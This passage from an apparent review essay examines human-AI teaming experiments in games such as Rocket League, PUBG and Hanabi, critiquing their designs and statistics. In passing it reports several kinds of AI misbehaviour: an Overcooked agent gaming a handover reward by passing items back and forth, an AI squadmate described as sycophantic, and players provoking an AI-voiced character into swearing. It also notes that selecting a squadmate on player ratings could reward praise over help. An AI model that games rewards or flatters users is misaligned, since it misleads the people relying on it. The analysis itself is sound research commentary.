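Whether the AI used speech or visual signals made no difference to people's trust in it. Speech helped people keep track of what was going on, which researchers call situation awareness. People also rated the quality of communication and the AI's performance lower when it used visual signals. Teams with two people did better than teams with one when the AI used visual signals, but worse when it used speech.

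This pattern could arise because voices compete for players' attention. Two people on a team can talk to each other, and an AI that also talks may interrupt them. The only person on a team has no other human to listen to and can follow the AI's voice. Visual signals give a Rocket League player something else to watch besides the ball and the other cars, but a second person can tell the first what they missed.

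The pattern does not tell a designer which kind of message to choose for a given team. It compares teams of different make-up within each kind of message, and the choice depends on comparing messages within each kind of team. Both rows of this invented example fit the reported pattern:

| | Two people, one AI | One person, two AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Visual signals | 60 points | 50 points |
| Speech | 65 points | 70 points |

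Here speech produces the better score in both kinds of team. If the first speech score were 55 instead of 65, the pattern would still hold, but visual signals would be better than speech for teams with two people.

Whether a message should be spoken or shown probably also depends on its content. *Help or Hindrance* (2025) tested a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency medical supplies, in a training exercise for medical teams. Spoken cues worked well for finding supplies and visual cues for reminding people of repeated tasks, and these pairings reduced the team's workload. A spoken direction is useful for a few seconds, whereas a reminder needs to stay visible until somebody acts on it. By this reasoning, a Rocket League AI might call out "I've got the ball" and use the colour of its car to show whether it is attacking or defending.

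### Emotion and broken trust

Some researchers have had AI teammates express emotion. In 2024, Mallick and colleagues published two studies that used Netrek, a team game of space combat in which players shoot down enemy ships and fight over planets. *The Pursuit of Happiness* examines how an AI teammate's expressed emotion affects the people working with it. *What You Say vs What You Do* asks whether positive expressions can help an AI convey what it intends. According to Hughes and Habli, the teams consisted of one person and five to seven AIs. Both the person and the AIs protected planets and destroyed enemies, but only the AIs captured planets.

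Emotion is hard to vary by itself because an emotional message usually carries information too. A player who receives the message "I'm excited to take that planet with you" also learns where the AI is going. If a team with this AI does better than a team with a silent one, the improvement may come from knowing the plan and not from the excitement. The right comparison is an AI that sends a neutral message with the same content, such as "I am going to take that planet."

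The final score is also a poor measure of the person's reaction, because one person makes up only an eighth to a sixth of a Netrek team. If all players contributed equally and a cheerful AI then raised the person's contribution by 10%, the team's total would rise by less than 2%. The person's own record and questionnaire answers are more likely to show an effect.

Schelble and colleagues' *Towards Ethical AI* (2024) tested how an AI teammate's unethical behaviour affects a team. Forty teams, each with two people and one AI, hunted targets in Arma III over three missions. In some teams the AI acted unethically and then either apologised or denied responsibility. People trusted both that AI and the team as a whole less, and neither the apology nor the denial restored their trust. The AI's ethics made no difference to the team's score, so scores alone would not have revealed the loss of trust.

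### Mood after a match in an online battle game

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplayer Online Battle Arena (MOBA) Games*, studied AI teammates as a remedy for the insults and bad temper common in games such as League of Legends. They recruited 122 people, mainly through universities in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, and analysed the answers of 111. Participants played from home. Each chose League of Legends or Honor of Kings and played one match with four human teammates, then another with four of the game's built-in AI teammates.

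After each match, participants rated their mood on a six-point scale. The average was 3.01 after playing with people and 4.62 after playing with AI teammates. The difference is nearly one standard deviation of the individual changes, which is large for an experiment of this kind. But the two matches also differed in other ways. Everyone played with people first, so practice and relief at nearly being finished could have affected the second rating. More seriously, the opponents in the second match were also AIs, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge were weaker than the AIs on the player's side.

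Detailed results from 56 of the players give an idea of how different the matches were:

| | Human teammates | AI teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 80% | 96% |
| Named most valuable player | 28% | 88% |
| Kills | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| Deaths | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Assists | 10.8 | 4.0 |

Winning more often can't explain the whole improvement in mood. The win rate rose by 16 percentage points, so to produce the average gain of 1.61, a win would have to raise a player's mood by ten points more than a loss, on a scale only five points wide. Personal success is a more plausible explanation. The share of players named most valuable rose by 60 percentage points, which would account for the full gain if players' moods were 2.7 points higher when they earned that title.

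These calculations assume that the 56 players were typical, which is doubtful. Normal matchmaking aims for a win rate of about 50%, so the 80% suggests that people who had won were more willing to send in their results, or that many of the players had formed strong teams with friends. Even if the true win rate with human teammates were 50%, each win would have to be worth 3.5 points, which is still implausibly large.

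The participants' ratings of their teammates are another reason to look for an explanation other than the AI. Participants rated whether their teammates helped them win, cared about them, played steadily and had a strategy. Human teammates scored 3.34 and AI teammates 3.40, a difference well within the range of chance. People felt much better after the second match, but they didn't think their teammates had been better.

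Players also seem to have cooperated less with AI teammates. An assist goes to a player who helps a teammate make a kill. Assists made up 64% of the kills a player contributed to with human teammates, but only 22% with AI teammates. With the AI, players were mostly killing weak opponents by themselves. The experiment gives good evidence that an easy match in which the player is the star improves a bad mood. To learn whether AI teammates themselves improve it, the researchers would have had to keep the opponents the same and have half of the participants play with the AI first.

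After rating their mood, participants watched a 27-second video of a toy robot that praised their play and invited them to talk about how they felt. After the video, mood ratings rose to 4.23 when participants had just played with people but fell to 4.31 when they had just played with AIs. The study had no control group that waited without watching the video, so some of the rise may be frustration wearing off.

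### Two drivers for one car

*Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments* (2026) put two partners in control of the same car in Rocket League, where each player usually has their own. The game requires steering, accelerating, boosting and jumping in quick succession, which is difficult for somebody with limited use of their hands or arms. A copilot can take over some of these controls.

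Thirteen people with such impairments played with a human copilot and with a software copilot. A human copilot has to be available whenever the player wants a game. Earlier tests of software copilots used purpose-built games and rarely included disabled players. The tests that did include them did not compare the software with human help.

Partners who share a car depend on each other far more than partners who drive separate cars. If an AI copilot jumps at the wrong moment, the person's car leaves the ground, whereas a person in a separate car can still reach the ball. This gives the person sharing a car an unusually strong reason to care whether the AI is predictable, and they may value that above its skill.

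A study in which 13 participants try both copilots can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. It is better suited to finding out how people divide the controls and where that arrangement fails. A copilot that works in Rocket League also directly benefits the people who play with it, whether or not the findings apply to pilots or surgeons.

### What a single session can establish

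Unlike tournaments and interviews, these experiments can use random assignment to show that a change in the AI caused a change in people, at least for the length of a session. Wang and colleagues' experiment lost this advantage because its fixed order meant that more than one thing changed at a time.

Even a well-run experiment usually tests only one AI per condition. A study with sixty participants may show a great deal about how people react to that particular program, but not necessarily how they would react to others of its kind. If the talkative version has an irritating voice, every participant hears it, so adding more participants won't remove the problem. Building several versions of each kind of teammate would protect against this, just as testing many people protects against one odd participant.

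Teams that last are harder to study, and people's reactions to an AI teammate may change over time. Someone who enjoys its unprompted messages for eight minutes may switch them off after a week, and someone who is wary of it at first may come to rely on it too much. Hughes and Habli class all three Rocket League teams as ad hoc, meaning that they form for one task and then disband. Live games offer longer records. According to the online appendices to *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, a multiplayer game added AI players of low skill, as judged by the average distance at which they eliminated opponents. People then played more and teamed up with friends more often. Live games provide data on far more players than a laboratory can, but they change in many ways at once, so it is harder to establish what caused a change in behavior.

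*Human-autonomy-teaming in e-sports* criticises the field's dependence on constrained laboratory settings and proposes professional gaming as an alternative. Studies in which novices play a short match for a small payment have weak ecological validity, meaning that their conditions do not closely resemble the setting their conclusions are meant for. Professionals play under pressure, know their teammates well and have a career at stake. They may also react differently to the same AI. An AI teammate that steps back to help a beginner learn to shoot has little to offer someone who already shoots better than it does. As AI teammates improve, more people will be less skilled than the AI, as beginners are now, and findings from weak agents may no longer apply.

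The experiments are also less independent than one would expect from their number. All three Rocket League studies in Hughes and Habli's sample, the Netrek studies and both Arma III studies come from researchers associated with Nathan McNeese's group at Clemson University. Seven researchers listed on Flathmann's two Rocket League papers are, between them, first authors of 11 of the 53 papers in the review. Shared methods make the results easier to compare, but a flaw in a questionnaire or game set-up could affect several studies at once. Papers from one group can also draw on the same participants. The finding that people improve when an AI teammate reduces its role would be much stronger if another laboratory replicated it with its own agent and a different game.

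## Interviews with professional players and AI squadmates in released games

Participants in laboratory studies usually play with an AI teammate for an hour or less. Professional players of EA Sports FC practise with AI teammates for whole seasons, and a company that adds an AI squadmate to a popular shooter can collect reactions from thousands of people, many more than an experiment can include. Researchers have less control over the conditions in both cases than they do in a laboratory.

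### Professional EA Sports FC players and coaches

*Human-autonomy-teaming in e-sports*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in March 2026, reports interviews with professional players and coaches from several European leagues. The study examined whether EA Sports FC meets the main criteria for a human-AI team, and whether its players describe the same elements of teamwork that earlier research had identified.

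They used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers read the transcripts repeatedly, label passages, group the labels into themes and revise the themes as they go. "Reflexive" means that the researchers' own judgement is considered part of the analysis, so a second team could reasonably arrive at different themes. The method is good for finding things that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, but it can't estimate how common they are.

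The researchers concluded that the game meets the key criteria and that the interviews reflect known elements of teamwork. They also found that research on human-AI teams has neglected adaptive learning, training and the formation of a team identity. All three develop slowly, so a short laboratory session would probably miss them. Interviews with professionals are unusual even in research on all-human e-sports teams. *Taking aim at research on esports teams*, a review of 92 articles, found mostly quantitative studies of non-professionals who play games like League of Legends.

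The argument for studying e-sports is that professionals make fast, emotional decisions in matches that would take place anyway. When EA changes how the AI footballers behave, every professional's teammates change on the same day. Researchers could therefore go beyond interviews and compare match records from before and after an update to see how quickly people adapt.

### One person and ten software footballers

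In the ordinary mode, the software moves ten of the eleven footballers. The person chooses the tactics before kick-off and can call for a run or send a second defender to press. Otherwise, the software footballers find their own positions, and a pass into space works only if one of them has started to run. The best reason for calling the software footballers teammates is that they move by themselves, unlike chess pieces, which a player also depends on.

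There are also reasons to doubt that the person and the software footballers form a team. The person can switch footballers, so the defender they are relying on now may be the one they control a second later. The software footballers can't suggest a different plan or refuse one. It is also unclear how many teammates the person has, since the ten other footballers have different strengths but run on the same software. The person is much like a coach who can step into any player's body. This arrangement fits the looser definition of a team, based on interdependence, better than the definitions that require two-way communication.

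Clubs mode would be a better comparison with Rocket League, because nobody can take over a teammate who makes a mistake. Professionals in the ordinary mode can tell researchers more about how people learn to work with software whose behavior they know well. The same software controls both players' teammates, so a professional's advantage has to come from skill, tactics and knowing how to use it.

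### Can interviews establish psychological fidelity?

The researchers wanted the interviews to establish the *psychological fidelity* of EA Sports FC, meaning that the game prompts the same mental processes as the real tasks it represents. Interviews can partly establish this. If professionals never thought about what the software footballers would do next, the game would be useless for studying how people anticipate an AI partner. The interviews are good evidence that the game is at least a candidate for such research.

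The interviews cover only the game, but judging its fidelity requires comparing it with the task it stands in for. A professional player might glance at the far side of the pitch to see whether a software defender has followed a runner, while a pilot might watch an autopilot for hours in case it fails. Both are monitoring an AI and might describe it in the same words, although the player makes quick checks in a crowded scene and the pilot has to stay alert while almost nothing happens. Asking pilots the same interview questions would help, but similar answers could still come from different mental processes.

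People also misreport their own behaviour, as most players did in the experiment on drawing enemy fire, so a professional's account of trusting an AI defender could be wrong too.

Other interview methods focus more closely on particular decisions. *Expert video game domain knowledge and decision-making* reports interviews with six expert players of Team Fortress 2, a shooter that includes a capture-the-flag mode. The interviews used the critical decision method, in which an expert recalls a difficult incident and the interviewer goes back over it, asking what the expert noticed and which options they considered. Researchers could check parts of such an account against a recording of the match.

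An experiment could test psychological fidelity more directly. Researchers could make the software defenders less reliable and record whether professionals check on them more often, then make an autopilot less reliable in a flight simulator and record whether pilots do the same. If the two groups responded alike to several such changes, the claim that the tasks share a mental process would be much stronger. Interviews can help researchers decide which changes to try.

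### Spoken orders in Ubisoft's *Teammates*

Games companies have recently given AI squadmates the ability to take part in a conversation, which the footballers in EA Sports FC lack. In November 2025, Ubisoft (2025) presented *Teammates*, a research project that takes the form of a short playable shooter. The player and two armed squadmates, Pablo and Sofia, search an enemy base for five missing members of a resistance group. A third character, Jaspar, has no body but can point out enemies, explain the story, change settings and pause the game.

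Players have given spoken orders to computer squadmates since at least SOCOM in 2002, but the early games recognised only fixed phrases. In *Teammates*, players can word orders as they like. According to Hypebeast's *Ubisoft Debuts Prototype Game With Voice-Controlled AI Teammates* (2025), Google's Gemini model and Ubisoft's own software interpret them using the speaker's tone and the surroundings. The squadmates can also consider what the player is looking at, so an order to stand behind a barrel can refer to a particular barrel.

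Such a system has to turn a player's free-form speech into an action the game can carry out. *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) describes AI companions for shooters that do this. "Stay on me" becomes a command to follow the player. "I'm hurt" contains no order, but the companion infers one and brings a medical kit. It refuses an order to attack another squad member. Human reviewers check the system's responses, and those they approve become new training data. This improves how well the companion understands orders, but not necessarily how useful it is, since Tencent's players lost more often with agents that followed randomly chosen commands.

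In an early scene of *Teammates*, the unarmed player meets two guards and can proceed only by telling the squadmates Pablo and Sofia where to take cover, whom to attack and when. Everyone therefore has to try the voice commands, but use of the commands in this scene is weak evidence of how often people would talk to a squadmate if they could shoot instead.

Ubisoft has run a closed test of the prototype with a few hundred players. Xavier Manzanares, who directs the company's work on generative AI in gameplay, said that people in early experiments quickly connected with the characters. Ubisoft has not reported any scores or a comparison group, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes the lack of a controlled study of outcomes.

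GameVibe's *Ubisoft Built AI Squadmates That Listen*, which draws on a report by the newsletter AI and Games, describes noticeable delays in the demonstration. The main models ran on Google's servers, and Ubisoft's data and AI director, Rémi Labory, wants to run models locally to shorten the delays. A delay matters little when a player asks about the story, but an order to shoot the guard on the left may be wrong by the time a squadmate acts on it.

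### Krafton's co-playable character for PUBG

Krafton, a South Korean company, put its AI squadmate into an already released game, PUBG: Battlegrounds, in which players land on an island, search for weapons and fight until one team is left. KRAFTON (2025) announced a public test of PUBG Ally for early 2026, and a two-week beta opened on 17 June. GamesBeat's *Krafton launches beta for AI ally in new PUBG arcade mode* describes a mode in which one person and an AI character called Ella form a team of two on a single map, Sanhok. Krafton calls Ella a "co-playable character" to distinguish her from ordinary non-player characters.

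Hyunseung Kim and Yujeong Son of Krafton described the design's two layers in an interview with NVIDIA, the chip company that helped develop it. A behaviour tree, a branching set of rules that the program rechecks many times a second, handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat. A small language model interprets what the player wants, chooses larger actions and writes Ella's replies. Ella can therefore return fire without waiting for the language model.

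If a player asks for a better gun sight, for example, speech recognition software turns the request into text. The language model then calls an observation tool, which returns a short description taken from the game's data, such as a list of nearby items. The model sends a reply to a speech generator and an action to the behaviour tree, and Ella says she has seen one and goes to fetch it. Events in the match can also start this process, so Ella can speak or act without being asked.

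Krafton tried larger models on remote servers, but they responded too slowly. It instead chose a model with two billion parameters that runs on the player's computer. At two bytes per parameter, the model would occupy about four gigabytes, half the memory of the smallest supported graphics card. The game also needs much of the card's memory, so Krafton compressed the model.

The developers limited what the small model had to learn by keeping to one map and one mode and fixing a list of items that Ella can use or recognise. They gave a larger model a full description of this limited game world, had it produce good answers and trained the small model to imitate them. The small model learned to recheck the game's data instead of relying on earlier data, because a statement about ammunition can be out of date within seconds.

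Between matches, Ella also stores a player's name, favourite weapons and landing places, personal details they have mentioned, and notable moments from earlier games. Kim and Son report that one player asked for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and that Ella looked for one unprompted in later matches. Remembering an item is useful, but it is easier than learning that a partner tends to charge ahead and needs cover. Krafton has given no comparable example of Ella changing her tactics to suit a player's style.

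The two layers also make a good result hard to interpret. A player may like Ella because she understands requests or because the behaviour tree makes her shoot well. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the tree and replacing the language model with a menu of fixed orders.

### Player reactions and published figures

Krafton collected far more data than any of the laboratory studies. It rented internet cafés to record tens of thousands of matches with real players, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. Luo and colleagues report that nearly 39,000 sessions were used in training. They also give the most informative published measurement of what players thought. When players were asked about recommending Ally, positive responses exceeded negative ones by 25.1 percentage points.

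That is a favourable result, but different sets of answers could produce it. If nobody was neutral, about 62.5% of players were positive about recommending Ally and 37.5% were negative. If 40% were neutral, about 42.5% were positive and 17.5% were negative. There is also no matching figure for a silent bot or a human stranger, so we can't tell whether people preferred Ally to the teammates they would otherwise have had.

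Krafton has probably come closer to answering such questions in private. Kim and Son describe combining surveys and written comments with A/B tests, in which different groups of players get different versions of Ally. They then tested selected versions with more than a thousand people. These comparisons helped the company choose between versions, but a test that gave some players the same squadmate without speech or memory would be more useful to outside researchers.

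The beta was also badly suited to measuring whether Ally helps people win. TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* reports that the opponents were other pairs of one person and one AI. If 30 such pairs enter a match and one wins, the average win rate is 1 in 30 however good Ally is. To measure Ally's effect, Krafton would have to mix these pairs with all-human pairs or give some of them a different AI.

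On an earnings call on 29 July, Krafton's chief executive, Kim Chang-han, called the response to Ally's entertainment value and quality positive but gave no figures. Moon Young-soo (2026), in *Krafton: PUBG Ally Received a Positive Response*, reports that the company was developing an improved version and considering whether it could earn money from it. By early December 2026, Krafton did not appear to have published how many people tried the mode, how many came back after the first match or how many complained. Hyunseung Kim was due to give a talk on 10 November that would cover lessons from the live release (AI and Games Conference, *From NPCs to Teammates*, 2026).

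Public reactions were less favourable than the company's account. TechRadar's writer found Ella artificial and "borderline sycophantic" and described online comments as more often mystified or scathing than curious. One complaint was that her chatter would distract players and cover sounds that reveal enemies' positions. But the writer was judging a demonstration video, and many of the commenters may not have played with her either. Their reactions are better evidence of how the idea appeals to PUBG players than of how well Ella works. Players who chose to join the beta were probably more favourable than average, so neither group represents the game's players as a whole.

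Fortnite's publisher, Epic Games, added an AI-voiced Darth Vader to the game in May 2025. Players could recruit him to their squad after defeating him, and some soon got him to swear. Epic fixed this the same day. Players of a released game may have more fun provoking an AI teammate than winning with it, unlike laboratory participants, who mostly try to do the task they are given.

### A partner people want to play with

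Krafton is trying to build a humanlike squadmate that people would want to team up with, rather than the strongest possible one. Seong Jun-sik, who heads its research on AI for games, said in July 2026 that players dislike bots that play too well. *Krafton: Players Dislike AI Bots That Are Too Good* (Kwak Min-gu, 2026) reports that the company was considering skill levels ranging from a bot that merely fills an empty place to one as good as a person. Tencent's players had shown a similar preference when they rated agents that helped them stand out above agents that won at least as often.

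*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) tests the same distinction on a small scale, with AI opponents instead of teammates. Fifteen people played against agents controlled by a behaviour tree, by reinforcement learning alone, or by a language model that planned for agents trained with reinforcement learning. Nine found the agents with a language model most humanlike, five chose reinforcement learning alone and one chose the behaviour tree. The agents with a language model also received the highest average rating for enjoyment, but the ratings did not follow the agents' win rates. With so few people, the nine-to-five split could easily be due to chance, and even the best agents scored no higher than neutral for human-likeness.

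A studio can reasonably choose the squadmate that players enjoy more, since people play games for fun and can stop whenever they like. The choice becomes a problem when researchers treat that squadmate as a model for teams with other purposes. Suppose one version warns players about their mistakes and raises their chance of winning, while another praises them and doesn't affect the result. If players rate the second version higher and the studio keeps selecting on ratings, its squadmate will become more pleasant without becoming more helpful. To detect this, researchers would need to record both player ratings and match results against comparable opponents.

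## Tests of transfer to robots, other shared tasks and workplaces

Researchers who use a game as a testbed want their findings to hold elsewhere, so they can look for the same results with robots, in tasks that have no opponent, and in paid work. Each of these settings differs from Rocket League or Quake in several ways at once, which makes reproducing a result there a fairly hard test. If the result disappears, there could be any of several reasons.

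### Robots that play capture the flag and football

In RoboFlag, one person commands a team of robots in a game of capture the flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with simulated robots. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. They could order a "play", a ready-made behaviour that the robots carry out on their own, steer a robot by hand by marking points on its route, or do both. The flexible interface improved performance.

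An example with invented numbers illustrates a possible reason. Suppose steering a robot takes three seconds, and each robot needs new instructions every 20 seconds. Steering all eight would take 24 seconds, so one person couldn't keep up. If six robots run plays, steering the other two takes six seconds and leaves 14 for watching the opponent. A person who could only order plays would have even more time to watch, but couldn't respond to a move that no play covers.

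RoboFlag is most like the ordinary mode of EA Sports FC. Its experiments support letting people choose how much to delegate, but they are less relevant to Rocket League, where nobody can take over a teammate's car.

People and robots play together in Aquaticus, a capture-the-flag game on the water. According to West Point's *Project Aquaticus*, the project began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015 and moved to the US Military Academy in 2019. *Integrating a Multi-Modal Interface in an On-Water Human-Robot Teaming Testbed* (Novitzky, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) describes people in motorised kayaks who give voice commands to small robot boats. A person can tell a robot to attack the flag, defend it, give cover or follow, and the robot does so until it receives another order. It avoids collisions and returns home after being tagged without needing a command.

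Sound was the main link between people, robots and the game, and some participants had trouble keeping track of what was going on. In the Rocket League experiment, speech helped people keep track better than visual signals did. These results are compatible because speech can work better than visual signals and still not be enough for someone steering a kayak to keep track of the game.

*Exploring Human-Robot Trust During Teaming in a Real-World Testbed* (Robinette, Novitzky and colleagues, 2019) covers seven games of a half-court version, each between one person and one robot. Participants trusted the robots more when the robots behaved more aggressively. But there were only seven games, and the robot was an opponent rather than a teammate. People may have meant that an aggressive robot seemed competent, not that they wanted to rely on it. Novitzky, Robinette and colleagues (2019), in *Aquaticus*,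 released recordings from the 2018 season that are more relevant because they cover people with both human and robot teammates.

Later competitions had no human players. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (2024) reports matches between teams of two robot boats in autumn 2023. Boats that cooperated by following rules beat boats trained with deep reinforcement learning, the reverse of the result in Quake, where DeepMind's agents easily beat the scripted bots. DeepMind's agents trained and competed in the same game, whereas the trained boats learned in a lightweight simulator and then competed on real water. The boats may also have had much less training than DeepMind's agents, which each played 450,000 matches, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. *The First International Maritime Capture the Flag Competition* (Dasgupta,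 Novitzky and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor with three boats on each side, again based on a simulator whose agents can be transferred to real boats.

RoboCup has tested ad hoc teamwork with football robots in drop-in matches, where teammates come from different research groups and run different software. Katie Genter, Tim Laue and Peter Stone analysed the 2014 contest for humanoid robots, which 23 groups entered. It consisted of fifteen 20-minute matches between teams of five, and the ranking combined goal difference with marks from human judges.

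Each match had ten places, so a robot played six or seven times on average. That is too few matches to isolate one robot's contribution from goal difference, which depends on all ten robots on the field. The judges' marks helped, though they brought in human opinion about what good teamwork looks like. This kind of ranking can show which robots work best with unfamiliar partners. To measure how much the lack of joint training reduces performance, the organisers would have to compare drop-in teams with equally skilled robots that had trained together.

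### Preferred partners in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi allows a simpler comparison of partners than Rocket League does. In the 2021 study *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, by Siu, Peña and colleagues, 29 people played three games with each of two programs. The programs were SmartBot, which follows written rules, many based on human conventions, and Other-Play, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Participants didn't know which program they were playing with, and the order varied.

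Other-Play is meant to stop agents that train together from developing private codes, such as using a hint about red cards to mean "discard your oldest card". An earlier learned agent scored 24 points out of 25 with a copy of itself but only 3 with agents from separate training runs. Other-Play agents avoid codes that depend on arbitrary choices, such as which colour carries the message, and their score fell only from 24.1 to 22.5 in the same comparison.

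Siu and colleagues expected people to do better with Other-Play and to prefer it, but they found no significant difference in score, and participants preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and how well they understood it. A sample of 174 games can't rule out a small difference in score, but the preference for SmartBot was much clearer than any such difference.

The follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), tested eight programs with 241 people. Each person played four games with one program and four with another. This time, some of the highest teamwork ratings went to learned programs, which were trained by a method called off-belief learning. The simplest version takes a hint to mean only what it reveals about the cards and ignores any code the partner might be using. More advanced versions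 assume the partner plays like the version one level below.

People may have preferred SmartBot in 2021 because they dislike partners whose moves they can't explain. Learning can also produce partners whose moves people can explain, so the preference doesn't mean that people dislike learned partners in general.

The gap between SmartBot and Other-Play also disappeared in 2025. Siu and colleagues describe the two programs' similar ratings as consistent with the 2021 study, but that study found a clear preference. The difference in design may explain the change. Everybody played with both programs in 2021, whereas in 2025 the software chose each person's two programs at random from eight. If all 28 pairings were equally likely, only eight or nine people played with both SmartBot and Other-Play. About 60 people rated each program, but most of them had compared it with one of the other six.

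The larger study also measured how well various statistics predict the ratings. When a program that moved at random was excluded, the team's score explained only about 4% of the variation in teamwork ratings. The variety of a program's actions, measured in games without people, explained about 9%. A program's performance with other kinds of program, which researchers often use to predict success with people, had no significant relation to the ratings.

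These percentages are less precise than they look. Measures taken from games between programs describe the program, not the individual participant, so there are only seven programs to compare after removing the random one. Seven different programs could easily change the order of the statistics. The result for the team's score is more reliable because each participant had a separate score.

Obvious blunders are a more concrete reason for disliking a partner. Participants could press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the program's card plays that they flagged, 43% involved a card already known to be unplayable. Such plays are rare, so people were noticing them. An AI can also make a good move that looks like a blunder because its benefit comes much later. Siu and colleagues suggest either training the AI to avoid these moves or explaining them to the partner in advance.

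### A partner that leaves targets for the person

*Human-AI Collaboration* tested a simpler kind of consideration in a game where a person and an AI catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. Each of the 287 participants played with two of five rule-based agents and chose the one they preferred, once with few targets on the screen and once with many, in either order.

A selfish agent ignored the person and planned the best route for itself. It collected more points than any other agent, but its human partners collected fewer than those of any other agent. People chose it in only 20% of comparisons when there were few targets and 23% when there were many. A second agent planned the same way but avoided any target the person was already pursuing, and people chose it in 65% and 62% of comparisons. Its teams scored slightly lower than the selfish agent's teams when there were few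 targets and at least as high when there were many.

People preferred agents whose score was close to their own, and they minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. Neither the person's own score nor the AI's predicted their choice well. When targets were scarce, people also disliked an agent that took the ones they were chasing. The Tencent and Rocket League studies found similar preferences for AI teammates that help people contribute.

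Equal scores don't always mean good cooperation, though, because a designer could produce them by slowing the AI down. One of the five agents did wait before choosing each new target. When there were few targets, people chose this agent in about half of the comparisons, less often than they chose the one that kept out of their way. Avoiding interference seems a better way to improve an AI partner than slowing it down.

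### What a partner learns from its training

Self-play trains agents to cooperate with copies of themselves rather than with people, so researchers have looked for training partners that can stand in for humans. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained agents to play Overcooked with a model of human play, and these agents cooperated better with people than self-play agents did. Other researchers avoided collecting human data by training each agent with a varied population of artificial partners.

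bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, compared three approaches in a herding game. A person and an AI drove three to five round cows into a marked circle. The person saw the field from ground level, while the AI worked from the positions of the players and the cows. All the AIs moved in the same way and differed only in how they chose the next cow. One followed rules that the researchers had worked out from human players, one learned by self-play and one learned alongside the rule-following AI. Each of the 62 participants played with one kind.

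The researchers measured how closely the choices and routes resembled those of human pairs in an earlier experiment. The rule-following AI resembled people most, followed by the AI trained beside it and then the self-play AI. This order is unsurprising, because the rules came from people's behaviour and the second AI had practised with the AI that followed them. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents likewise became less like human players later in their training.

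Resembling a person is useful only if it makes cooperation easier, and the experiment gives little sign that it did. Participants' routes were about equally typical with all three partners. Their choices of cow differed only in trials with five cows, where people paired with the rule-following AI chose more typically than people paired with the AI trained alongside it. People paired with the self-play AI didn't differ significantly from either group. The published comparison doesn't include team results or participants' opinions, so the least humanlike AI could still have been the best partner.

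*Beyond Partner Diversity*, a 2026 Overcooked study, measured team scores for pairs and for teams of two people and one AI. Its new agent first learns from teams whose members earn a reward for making their teammates more likely to take useful follow-up actions. It then learns to recognise how its current team is working and to steer the team towards patterns that have scored well. When the designers instead rewarded handovers directly, agents could earn the reward by passing items back and forth without getting closer to serving any food. Designers of football agents face the same risk when they reward passes.

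Ten individuals and ten pairs each played with three AIs. They used three kitchens, which differed in how much the cooks depended on each other. The new agent did significantly better than both of the other AIs in one kitchen with one person and in a different kitchen with two. In the other four combinations of kitchen and team size, neither comparison was significant. With only ten teams of each size, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

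The researchers had also tested the agents with a language model playing the human's part, instructed to be agreeable, extraverted or neurotic. In the kitchen that works like an assembly line, the new agent's average score with these partners was 107% higher than one rival's in teams of two and 76% higher in teams of three. With one real person, the advantage was 16%, close to the 17% that ordinary simulation had predicted, and with two real people it was not significant. A language model that sounds like a person may therefore be a worse substitute for one than a simpler program, at least for predicting scores.

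The game advanced only after every player had chosen an action, so people had time to think. This makes it less like Rocket League than the usual version of Overcooked is, and people might find an agent that succeeds under these rules harder to follow at full speed. People still trusted the agents less than they trusted human teammates.

### When an expert plays the AI

In all these comparisons, people had different artificial partners. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, instead used a Wizard of Oz design to study what happens when people think they have an AI on the team. Three players, each with only a partial view, flew a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. One controlled its thrust, another its left and right turns, and the third its movement up and down.

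Ten teams consisted of three ordinary participants. On another 12, the researchers told two participants that the third player, Alice, was an advanced AI, when Alice was actually an experimenter who knew the task well. These teams passed through significantly fewer rings, despite having an expert member. Their participants also talked less, made more control movements and had wider pupils, a sign of arousal. Alice's control movements were about as frequent as those of the person in the same role on the other ten teams.

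The study's design allows more than one explanation. The obvious one is that people coordinated badly because they thought they were working with a machine. But the researchers tested the all-human teams first and then recruited new people for the second phase. The third player on the all-human teams was also a beginner learning along with the others, while on the remaining teams it was someone trained to behave consistently. A beginner may adapt more to two other beginners than an expert following instructions would.

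A cleaner test would use the expert on every team and tell half the participants that Alice was a person. If the gap remained, the label would be the most likely cause.

In Qin and colleagues' trials, all-human teams did better whether players could speak freely, could use only a few command words or were banned from talking, so reduced conversation can't explain the whole gap. Constant small corrections are a more plausible explanation, since one pilot's unnecessary turn forces the others to adjust.

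Experience didn't solve the problem. Participants' opinions of Alice improved over the three sessions, but the difference between the groups, which was not significant in the first session, was clear in the second and third. Researchers relying on ratings would have concluded that the teams were getting better at working with Alice.

### Replacing a player in Super Mario

*Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) used a game from Super Mario Party as a small model of a company. Two pairs of players collected ingredients from a shared area of the screen, and each player had to avoid running into their partner or the other pair. The 110 pairs played 12 one-minute rounds. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some pairs with the game's built-in AI.

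Bruce Kogut gave the main figures in an interview with Harvard Business Review. Playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients a round, while people averaged 6.4 and only 3% of them did better than the AI. Yet in the first round after the change, pairs with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than pairs that had kept both members. The gap was about 4% over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last.

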